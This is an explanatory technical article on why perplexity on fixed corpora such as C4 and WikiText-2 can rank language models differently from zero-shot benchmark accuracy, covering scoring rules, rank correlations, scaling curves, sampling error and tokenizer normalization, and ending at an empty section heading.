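# Why perplexity on a fixed web corpus can rank language models differently from their task accuracy

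## What perplexity and zero-shot accuracy measure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given what comes before it. Researchers rank such models in two main ways: by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training (lower is better), and by accuracy, the share of benchmark questions it answers correctly. The two rankings can disagree. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed about half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model by several methods. The version made with FLAP had a lower perplexity on web text than the version made with Wanda (13.64 against 13.94), but it was less accurate on average over eight question-answering benchmarks (66.5% against 68.1%).

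A rank reversal occurs when perplexity orders two models one way and accuracy orders them the other. This pair is a clean example because neither the training text nor the tokenizer can explain the reversal. Both models started from the same parent, which the researchers trained on 200 billion tokens (the whole words or pieces of words that a model predicts), and both then trained on the same further 50 billion. They also share a tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens.

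Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, cite papers from 1997 and 1999 that found perplexity a poor predictor of performance on downstream tasks. Dudy and Bedrick call perplexity an intrinsic measure, because it scores a model on its own training objective, and task accuracy an extrinsic measure.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, starting from a marker for the beginning of the text, gave the four words the probabilities below. (The numbers are invented.)

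| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The negative natural logs of the probabilities the model gave to the four actual next tokens add up to 10.127. Dividing by four gives their average, 2.53, which is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.53, or about 12.6. For a whole corpus, the loss is the sum of the negative logs for every token in every document, divided by the total number of tokens.

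Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, describe perplexity as an average "branch factor". A perplexity of 12.6 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely words. A perfect score would be 1, which no model reaches on new text because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will use next.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, not on how it spread the remaining probability over the wrong tokens. A single token can also change the result a lot. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.02, with the other three predictions unchanged, the loss would fall to 1.96 and the perplexity to 7.1.

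Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer makes out of a text. Bits per byte removes that dependence. It is the total log loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, or, in the form that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

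The chocolate sentence has a total loss of 10.127 nats (natural-log units), or 14.61 bits. It is 23 bytes long, including spaces, so the model's loss is 0.635 bits per byte.

### What a lower loss means

Write p for the true distribution of the next token in some kind of text and q for the distribution the model predicts. The expected loss is then the cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. A line of algebra splits it in two:

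−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + KL divergence from text to model

The entropy is the uncertainty in the text itself. A writer might continue "I really like" in many ways, so even a model that assigned the exact probability to each continuation would still have this much loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from assigning the wrong probabilities. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Because a test corpus is only a sample from p, the loss measured on it is an estimate of the cross-entropy, though a good one if the corpus is large.

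The entropy does not depend on q, so it is the same for every model tested on that text and cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. On C4, the web text of the opening example, the FLAP version had a loss of 2.613 nats and the Wanda version 2.635, and the difference of 0.022 is entirely a difference in KL divergence. Ranking models by loss therefore ranks them by how close they are to one particular text. Nobody knows the entropy of C4, so we cannot tell how far either model is from perfect.

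Two language models can rank differently by loss on different corpora. For example, suppose "I really like" is followed in one corpus by "chocolate" half the time, "tea" a quarter of the time and "cheese" a quarter of the time. Model A has learned exactly those odds, while model B has swapped the odds of "chocolate" and "tea". On this corpus A has a loss of 1.04, all of it entropy, and B has a loss of 1.21. In a second corpus, "tea" follows half the time and "chocolate" a quarter of the time, as B predicts. The entropy is still 1.04, but now B has the loss of 1.04 and A has the loss of 1.21. Neither model has changed, so it would be odd to call either one better on this evidence without saying which corpus the comparison uses.

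### C4 and WikiText-2

The two texts that turn up most often in such comparisons are fixed corpora, meaning that they stay the same while models change.

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity et al., 2016) introduced WikiText-2, the older corpus, which consists of Wikipedia articles rated "Good" or "Featured". Its test set has 60 articles and 245,569 tokens. The corpus was meant to replace the Penn Treebank, then the usual test text, which researchers used in lower case, without punctuation and with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. WikiText was free, while some larger corpora had restrictive licences. It also kept articles whole, while other large corpora had their sentences in random order and so couldn't be used to test whether a model could use long contexts.

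Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) created C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, as training data in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started with the April 2019 text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages containing a word from a list of obscenities and, to remove computer code, pages with a curly bracket. This left about 750 gigabytes of mostly English prose, which they published because earlier collections were unavailable, narrower in scope or more lightly filtered. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) added two versions, one without the word list and one filtered only by language. When researchers report "C4 perplexity", they normally mean the loss on a sample of held-out pages. Xu and colleagues,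 for instance, used 256 stretches of 8,192 tokens.

WikiText and C4 are common choices for measuring perplexity because they are free, they need no answer key, and perplexity on either is quick to compute. Habit is probably the other reason, especially in research on compression, which makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Many compression methods need a small sample of text to decide which weights to alter and how. According to *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), the original work on the well-known method GPTQ used WikiText for this, and the original work on AWQ used C4. Researchers still use the same generic text even when the compressed model is meant for a specialised field such as finance.

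### How a multiple-choice question gets its score

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators usually score the model without having it write anything.

Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the evaluation software that Xu and colleagues used, describe the procedure. For each answer option, the evaluator appends the option to the question, runs the combined text through the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens only. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer.

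Summing log-probabilities penalizes long answers, since each extra token adds another negative number. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the model gives the single token "oxygen" a log-probability of −2.0 and the two tokens of "carbon dioxide" −1.9 and −0.3. The totals are −2.0 and −2.2, so the model gets the question wrong. Many evaluators divide by the number of tokens, which makes the scores −2.0 and −1.1, so the model gets it right. Others divide by the number of bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, which corrects for answers that are likely in any context. The same model, with the same probabilities, can therefore have different accuracies under different rules.

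Perplexity and likelihood-scored accuracy are both computed from the log-probabilities of tokens, but accuracy depends on how the options rank against one another, while perplexity depends on the absolute size of the probabilities (Mingxue Xu, 2026, *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*). If a change to a model lowers the total log-probability of every option by one nat, its loss on that text gets worse but its answers stay the same. Accuracy can also change while perplexity stays almost the same. In the photosynthesis example, a shift of 0.3 nats on one option would turn a wrong answer into a right one, but a shift that small on a handful of tokens would barely change the average over a corpus of two million.

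The correlation between perplexity and accuracy varies with the benchmark. Mingxue Xu compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and computed the Pearson correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when they lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was 0.77 for HellaSwag, where the model must find the most plausible continuation of a passage, and 0.75 for PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. It was 0.45 for WinoGrande, whose makers had filtered out questions that could be answered from surface patterns in the wording, and 0.20 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Xu attributes the BoolQ result to its scoring, which uses a single token, while HellaSwag and PIQA compare whole sequences. That is plausible, but BoolQ is the only one of the six benchmarks with single-token scoring, so we cannot separate the effect of the scoring rule from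 that of the subject matter using these results.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then grade the text. This is the only option for many commercial models, because their interfaces do not reveal log-probabilities. A model can then also fail by not finishing its reasoning, stopping at the wrong point, or stating the result in a form the grader cannot find. Ye and colleagues used both kinds of scoring on compressed versions of one model. They scored six financial classification tasks by the likelihood of the labels, so that a damaged model could not lose points for formatting alone. On four sets of exam and numerical questions, they had the model write up to 2,048 tokens, and another language model graded the answers for three of these sets. Ranking the versions by WikiText perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by average loss of classification score, but not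 the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the generated answers. The GPTQ version had better perplexity than the AWQ version (7.49 against 7.62) but lower accuracy (57.2% against 61.0%). The generated-answer tasks also required far more arithmetic, so the scoring method may not be the cause of the difference.

### Comparing two rankings

A rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, measures how similarly two lists order the same models. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when a model's place in one list doesn't help predict its place in the other.

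The eight pruned models from Xu and colleagues illustrate a middling value. In the table, "U" marks methods that may remove any individual weight, and "2:4" marks methods that must remove two of every four weights.

| Pruning method | WikiText-2 perplexity | Rank | Average accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 7.97 | 1 | 66.5% | 5 |
| Wanda-U | 8.37 | 2 | 68.1% | 1 |
| SparseGPT-U | 8.44 | 3 | 67.5% | 2 |
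| Sheared LLaMA | 8.63 | 4 | 65.9% | 7 |
| SparseGPT-2:4 | 8.90 | 5 | 66.7% | 3.5 |
| Minitron-width | 9.01 | 6 | 66.3% | 6 |
| Wanda-2:4 | 9.15 | 7 | 66.7% | 3.5 |
| Minitron-depth | 9.41 | 8 | 64.4% | 8 |

The Spearman correlation between these two orders is 0.5. Of the 28 pairs among the eight models, 19 have the same order on both measures, eight are rank reversals, and one is tied on accuracy.

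Four of the eight reversals may be due to chance. Based on the sampling errors that Xu and colleagues list for each benchmark, each model's average over all eight benchmarks is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, and in these four reversals the two models are no more than 0.4 points apart. FLAP and Wanda-U are 1.6 points apart, which is harder to attribute to chance. But nearly all of that gap comes from OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions on which Wanda-U scored 40.8% and FLAP 27.6%, barely better than guessing. Both models average 72.0% over the other seven benchmarks, and FLAP is ahead by almost nine points on BoolQ.

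## When lower loss goes with higher accuracy

The eight pruned models above came from one parent, and their WikiText-2 perplexities lay between 7.97 and 9.41. When models differ more than this in perplexity, for example because one has ten times as many parameters as another, the one with the lower loss is nearly always more accurate.

### Average error as a function of loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models from scratch, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on one of three large text collections: C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb. The researchers then measured each model's loss on held-out C4 pages and its error, meaning the share of questions it got wrong, averaged over 17 tasks. The error fell smoothly as the loss fell, along the curve

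Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. A model with a very high loss has an error close to ε. Because perplexity (PP) is the exponential of the loss, the curve can also be written as Err = ε − k · PP^(−γ).

A special case shows why a formula of this shape is reasonable. Suppose a task requires a three-token answer, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/PP. The probability of the whole answer is then PP^(−3), so the error is 1 − PP^(−3), which is the formula with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = 3. Lowering the perplexity from 2 to 1.5 raises the probability of a correct answer from 12.5% to 29.6%. Real tasks don't fit this case exactly, and the formula uses perplexity on web pages, not on answers, so Gadre and colleagues left all three constants free.

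Error always rises with loss along this curve, so loss and error rank any two models that lie exactly on it in the same order. The slope, kγ · exp(−γL), is larger at low loss, so the same reduction in loss improves accuracy more for a model whose loss is already low.

To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted its constants to six small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value for the model trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for RefinedWeb. The 0.05% is probably partly luck, since the RedPajama prediction was off by 10.64% when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit.

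The result applies to base models, which have had no training after pretraining, and holds among those trained on the same data, since the curve can shift when the training data change. Accuracy here is an average over selected tasks. From a list of 46, the researchers kept only those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored ten points or more above chance. This was sensible, because a task on which every model guesses can't show which model is better, but it also makes a clean curve more likely.

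### Models from different developers

All of Gadre and colleagues' models had the same tokenizer and similar designs. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link among 31 public base models that varied in both. Nineteen were general-purpose models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, from series such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. The other twelve specialised in code or mathematics.

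The main risk in such a comparison is that some models have already seen the test text. Nobody outside the developers knew exactly what these models had trained on, so Huang and colleagues collected the newest text they could find: 131 million characters of web pages from September and October 2023, 98 million characters of code (mainly Python) from June to September 2023, and 101 million characters of mathematics papers from September and October 2023. They paired each text with benchmarks on a similar subject, twelve in all. They gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens and measured loss in bits per character, which is nearly the same as bits per byte for plain English text.

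The Pearson correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93 across all three subjects, so models with fewer bits per character tended to score higher. The correlation was −0.935 for knowledge and common sense, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. The mathematics figure leaves out three Qwen models, which showed signs of having been trained on questions from two of the benchmarks.

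A correlation this strong still leaves room for reversals. Huang and colleagues list the bits per character on web text and the average knowledge and common-sense score of each general-purpose model, so it is possible to count them:

| Models compared | Pairs | Same order | Rank reversals | Tied on loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 general-purpose models | 171 | 152 | 18 | 1 |
| The seven with 6 to 7 billion parameters | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
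| The six largest | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

About one pair in ten is a reversal overall, compared with eight in 28 among the pruned models. Among the six largest models, lower loss predicted the more accurate of two models no better than chance. Their average scores ranged from 61.0% to 63.2%, and Huang and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt can move a benchmark score by about two points. The strong overall correlation comes mostly from differences between small and large models, since greater size improves both loss and accuracy. The correlation is weaker within a narrower range of models, even if the underlying relation is the same, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

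Llama-2-13B had a lower loss on web text than the smaller Mistral-7B (0.581 bits per character against 0.605), but Mistral-7B had the higher average score (57.1% against 55.7%). Mistral-7B was ahead on all five knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on one and 0.3 on another. On code and on mathematics, Mistral-7B had both the lower loss and the higher score.

A straight line fitted to the 19 models gains about 1.4 points of accuracy for every 0.01 bits per character reduction in loss, with a root-mean-square error of 1.9 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, then for two models 0.01 bits apart, the one with lower loss will have lower accuracy about 30% of the time. This probability falls to about 15% at 0.02 bits and about 2% at 0.04 bits. For comparison, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B are 0.085 bits apart.

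Error in measuring loss explains hardly any of this scatter. When Huang and colleagues drew three samples of web text, a model's bits per character typically varied by only 0.002, which corresponds to about 0.3 points of accuracy. In their tests, the correlation stopped getting stronger once the text reached about three million characters. The choice of text matters more. For MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, accuracy had a correlation of −0.890 with loss on web pages and −0.930 with loss on textbooks.

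*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with more recent models and at first found no clear correlation between loss and accuracy. One problem was the format of the answers, which the grading software could not always read. On one Python benchmark, it extracted nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. Some developers had also mixed instruction-tuning data (examples of requests with good responses) into pretraining, which raised their models' scores.

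Xuyang and colleagues therefore gave every model a short extra round of training on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' formats, and stopped when the software could extract code from 99% of the answers. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to one. They also used nine benchmarks instead of three, and new test code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was then −0.956. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the formatting.

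They conclude that the relation is logarithmic rather than linear. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a curve that always falls puts the models in the same order as a falling straight line. Only scatter around the curve can reverse that order.

### Equal loss and different training

If loss captured everything relevant about a model, two models with the same loss would have the same accuracy no matter how they were trained. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, have some of the best evidence for this. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from one corpus, Dolma-3. Some models were trained on each document once, some on the same documents many times, and some on the documents plus paraphrases written by another language model.

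Qin and colleagues then plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks (LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD) against bits per byte on held-out Dolma-3 documents. Runs with different model sizes and training methods all fell on a single curve. The researchers call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once you know the loss, knowing the training method doesn't help you predict capability.

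This is close to the best possible case for perplexity. All the models had the same architecture and source corpus, the test text came from that corpus too, and the largest model was more than forty times the size of the smallest. Qin and colleagues made a second plot for harder benchmarks, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), on which models this small score almost nothing. It shows the bits per byte of the correct answer given the question, instead of accuracy. Those runs also fell on one curve, but that is weaker evidence because it compares one kind of loss with another.

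*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports the opposite result: models with the same pretraining loss and different results on downstream tasks. There were three ways to produce such models:

- Continuing to train after the loss had stopped improving. The later versions of a model still tended to do better on downstream tasks.
- Changing the training algorithm. Models trained with standard algorithms did better than adversarially trained models with the same loss.
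- Changing the size. Larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* explains this by implicit bias. Many settings of a model's parameters can have the same loss, and a training algorithm tends to reach some of them more than others. When standard algorithms run for longer, they tend towards settings that transfer better to other tasks. This is consistent with the mathematics of the loss, because two models can have the same KL divergence from a text while making their errors in different places. Even two models with no errors on that text can behave differently on inputs it rarely contains.

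The two findings may be compatible, because the 2022 result is strongest when the loss is already near its lowest possible value. At that point all the models have almost the same loss, so any differences in downstream results must have another source. Qin and colleagues' models were not near that point. They fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to the runs that saw each document once, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become. Their estimate of E is 1.35 nats. With their other constants, a 600-million-parameter model with unlimited data would still have a loss of about 2.0. So the losses in their experiments had plenty of room to differ, and the differences went with differences in accuracy. Whether the single curve would survive among very large models that are much closer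 to E is unknown.

### Averages and single tasks

Most of the tight curves described so far are for averages over several benchmarks, and single benchmarks can behave quite differently. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 3%, but these were their misses on four individual tasks:

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | 17-task average |
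|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The likely reason is that overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Accuracy on HellaSwag is especially hard to predict from small models, perhaps because the smallest ones do little better than guessing, so their scores can't be used to estimate how quickly accuracy will rise in larger models.

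Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted all 46 of Gadre and colleagues' original tasks by how performance changed with loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse as loss fell, rose and then fell (or the reverse), was very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

This is a serious problem for predicting a particular score, but less so for ranking models by perplexity. If accuracy stays flat and then jumps, the model with the lower loss is still at least as accurate. Rankings reverse systematically only on tasks where accuracy falls over some range of improving loss, while on the noisy and trendless tasks they reverse at random. Gadre and colleagues had already set aside 29 of the 46 tasks because their 154-million-parameter models did not score far enough above chance,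 so some of the irregular tasks may also have been too hard for the models.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten of these tasks with results from another project that had trained models on several of the same kinds of data. They measured the loss of 200 of that project's checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on C4, so that both sets of models had the same horizontal axis. Three of the ten tasks had different trends in the two sets:

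- On CommonsenseQA, accuracy went both up and down with loss in Gadre and colleagues' models and followed a clean curve in the other project's. The two projects had formatted the questions differently, and Gadre and colleagues had used fewer answer choices.
- On BoolQ, the other project's models had no visible trend, and Gadre and colleagues' models had a clearer one. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to range, because the other project's models covered too narrow a span of losses for a trend to appear.
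- On MMLU, accuracy improved with loss in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

Even with the same test corpus and benchmark, the strength of the link between lower loss and higher accuracy depends on which models are compared and how the evaluator presents the questions.

### Scoring rules and filtered questions

Some benchmarks have a weaker link to perplexity than others in the same set of models. Xu's correlations for compressed models, some of which appeared in the previous section, fall steadily from one benchmark to the next:

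| Benchmark | What the evaluator scores | Options | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Whole sequence | 4 | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Whole sequence | 2 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Whole sequence | 4 | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Whole sequence | 4 | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Whole sequence, filtered questions | 2 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Single token | 2 | 0.20 |

These figures compare accuracy with perplexity on WikiText-2 for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and instruction-tuned Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion, after low-rank compression, which replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of smaller ones. The models therefore differ because of compression damage and size, not pretraining methods. The choice of models affects the correlation. For ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Xu's correlation is 0.62, but Huang and colleagues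 found one with a magnitude of 0.91 among uncompressed models from different developers.

Xu's explanation for the order of the benchmarks starts with the scoring rule, under which small improvements on each token add up over a whole sequence. Suppose a better model gains 0.05 nats per token on natural text, and the correct ending of a HellaSwag passage is 20 tokens long. The correct ending then gains a full nat. If the wrong endings gain less because they are less natural, the model will now choose correctly in many close cases. On BoolQ, the scoring only compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Both are common words that fit equally well after a question, and a gain of 0.05 nats on a single token will rarely change the answer.

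The second factor is adversarial filtering, which removed easily guessed questions from WinoGrande. Each remaining question has a blank and two candidate nouns to fill it. Since both completed sentences sound natural, being better at predicting ordinary prose helps less. Filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag also used an adversarial procedure, to pick wrong endings that would fool the models of 2019, and it has the highest correlation of the six. Filtering against one year's models may have little effect on later ones.

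The third factor is subject matter. Finishing a passage sensibly is close to what a language model does in pretraining, while choosing between two equally fluent science answers depends on knowing the science. Xu concludes that perplexity is a reliable stand-in for accuracy only on benchmarks like HellaSwag and PIQA, and that on the others evaluators need to measure accuracy directly or calibrate for the task. This seems right as practical advice, but the causal account is tentative because six benchmarks are too few to separate the three factors, and Xu did not compute confidence intervals for the correlations that predict compression damage.

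### How large a gap in accuracy must be

Accuracy on a benchmark is an estimate from a limited number of questions, so some rank reversals are produced by chance. Suppose that a model would get 70% of all possible questions of some kind right, and that a benchmark contains 1,000 of them. The standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) = 0.0145

or about 1.4 percentage points. In 95% of such benchmarks the score would lie within 2.8 points of the true value. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, the range is 3.1 points either way.

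The standard error of the accuracy gap between two models depends on whether they answered the same questions. If each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, and both had a true accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.0 points, √2 times that of one model's accuracy, and the gap would have to be about 4 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. If they answered the same n questions, only those that exactly one of them got right affect the gap. If d is the share of such questions, the standard error is approximately √(d/n).

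| Share of the 1,000 questions that exactly one model got right | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 42% (unrelated mistakes, both models at 70%) | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

Two compressed versions of the same model will probably be near the top of this table, and two models from different developers further down. Confirming a one-point gap between models that differ on 10% of questions would take about 3,800 questions.

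On the line through Huang and colleagues' 19 models, a gap of two points in average accuracy corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.014 bits per character. If two models are closer in loss than this, the expected gap in accuracy is too small for a 1,000-question benchmark to confirm, even if the models differ on only 10% of the questions. The two rankings should therefore often disagree among such models from sampling noise alone.

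In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models for many passes over the same 75 million tokens of web text. With ordinary training, a model soon memorizes data repeated this way, and its loss on new text starts to rise. To delay this, the researchers altered the training examples by replacing some input tokens with random ones, presenting half of the texts in reverse, or having the model predict a token a few places ahead instead of the next one. They then measured loss on held-out web text and zero-shot accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column below gives average accuracy without COPA, the benchmark in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

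| Alteration to the training examples | Loss | Mean accuracy | Mean without COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random tokens, reversed texts, later tokens | 3.792 | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| Reversed texts, later tokens | 3.824 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 15% random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| Later tokens | 3.870 | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| 15% random tokens, reversed texts | 3.884 | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| 15% random tokens, later tokens | 3.909 | 41.2% | 38.4% |
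| Reversed texts | 3.910 | 42.5% | 39.1% |
| None | 4.000 | 41.0% | 38.7% |

All seven altered versions had a lower loss and a higher mean accuracy than the unaltered one. Beyond that, the rankings agree only loosely. The most accurate model had the fourth-lowest loss. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.59 for all eight models and 0.38 without the unaltered one. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 95% level.

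The accuracies are very close to what guessing would produce. Three of the five benchmarks have two options per question and the other two usually have four, so guessing would average about 40%. The COPA scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with a test of only 100 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 100 questions is 5 points, which alone adds a standard error of 1 point to the five-benchmark average. The most accurate model ranks first only because it scored 60% on COPA, where the unaltered model scored 50%. Without COPA, it ranks second, and one of the altered versions falls below the unaltered model.

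For this reason, Chen and colleagues rank their methods by loss and treat the accuracy figures only as supporting evidence, which is the better choice for models of this size. The reversals in their table could have come from chance alone, so they don't show whether loss misses something important about these models.

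## How tokenizers, context length and formatting change the score

Some disagreements between the two rankings come from how researchers compute perplexity. Two researchers can get perplexities 15% apart for the same model and text because they split the text into different windows. Perplexity can also rank two models with different tokenizers in the wrong order, even when one researcher scores both with identical settings.

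### Why longer tokens raise perplexity

A model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. Suppose two models both give the word "velociraptor" a probability of 1/64. One has a single token for the word, so its perplexity on the word is 64. The other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, so its perplexity is 8, even though both models predict the word equally well. Dudy and Bedrick, who use the same word as an example, call perplexities from different tokenizers "numerically incomparable".

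The same thing happens over a whole corpus:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 9 |
| Bits per token (log₂ of perplexity) | 3.00 | 3.17 |
| Bits per byte | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Model B has the higher perplexity but predicts the text better, encoding it in about 8% fewer bits. With tokens of that length, B would still predict the text better than A at any perplexity below 10.9.

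Some researchers report byte-level perplexity instead. *zip2zip* (2025) defines it as perplexity raised to the power 1/(bytes per token), which gives 1.68 for A and 1.61 for B. Byte-level perplexity always ranks models in the same order as bits per byte. Both measures also work for models that read single bytes and have no tokenizer, such as those in *Byte Language Models* (2026).

### The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark

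Taylor and McCoy proposed another conversion, the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, in a post on the Alignment Forum. They restate every model's perplexity as if it had used Llama 3's tokenizer. If model M cuts the text into n tokens and Llama 3 cuts it into n₀, then M's total loss is n × ln(PPL). Spreading that total over n₀ tokens gives

normalized perplexity = PPL^(n/n₀)

*ChocoLlama* (2024), a project that adapted Llama models to Dutch, normalized perplexity to Llama 2's tokenizer. By that measure, the unmodified Llama 3 predicted Dutch text better than versions of Llama 2 given further training on Dutch.

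Taylor and McCoy counted the tokens that each family's tokenizer makes from the WikiText-2 test split. Dividing the split's length, about 1.29 million bytes, by each count gives the bytes per token below. The last column shows what a perplexity of 8 becomes after normalization.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Bytes per token | A perplexity of 8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 288,768 | 4.47 | 8.00 |
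| Llama 4 | 288,252 | 4.48 | 7.97 |
| Gemma | 294,912 | 4.37 | 8.36 |
| Qwen | 299,008 | 4.31 | 8.61 |
| DeepSeek | 305,152 | 4.23 | 9.00 |
| Mixtral | 328,704 | 3.92 | 10.67 |

Among 18 models with between 0.5 and 236 billion parameters, correcting for token count changed the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B the most, raising it by 21.6%, from 4.10 to 4.99. The correction raises perplexity to a power that depends on the token count. Mixtral 8x22B has the same token count and therefore the same exponent, but its perplexity rose by only 16.3% because it was lower to begin with.

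The 18 models form 153 pairs, and normalization reverses the order of four of them:

| Pair | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B | 4.10, 4.74 | 4.99, 4.90 | 0.519, 0.513 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26, 6.40 | 6.68, 6.40 | 0.613, 0.600 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 4 Scout | 8.42, 8.84 | 9.09, 8.81 | 0.713, 0.703 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B | 9.80, 10.20 | 10.63, 10.20 | 0.763, 0.750 |

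Only four pairs change order because most pairs differ so much in size that a correction of a few percent can't reverse them. The tokenizer affects the ranking when two models are already close.

Normalized perplexity and bits per byte always rank models in the same order, because both divide a model's total loss by a number that is the same for every model. Normalized perplexity gives values that look familiar to people used to Llama 3, but they depend on the reference tokenizer, so values normalized to different tokenizers are not comparable.

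Taylor and McCoy also fitted a line to the 13 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token):

ln(normalized perplexity) ≈ 2.48 − 0.296 × ln(billions of parameters)

According to this line, doubling the number of parameters lowers normalized perplexity by 18.5%. Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token, has a normalized perplexity of 8.81, far above the roughly 5.2 expected of a dense model with 17 billion parameters. Taylor and McCoy suspect that its architecture is inefficient, but with only one such model, they can't tell whether the architecture or the training data is responsible.

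The benchmark uses one English corpus, which has been public since 2016, and token counts on code or other languages would give different corrections. The post doesn't state the window length. Most importantly for ranking, Taylor and McCoy did not measure task accuracy, so their results can't show whether normalized perplexity predicts it better than raw perplexity does.

### What bits per byte does not remove

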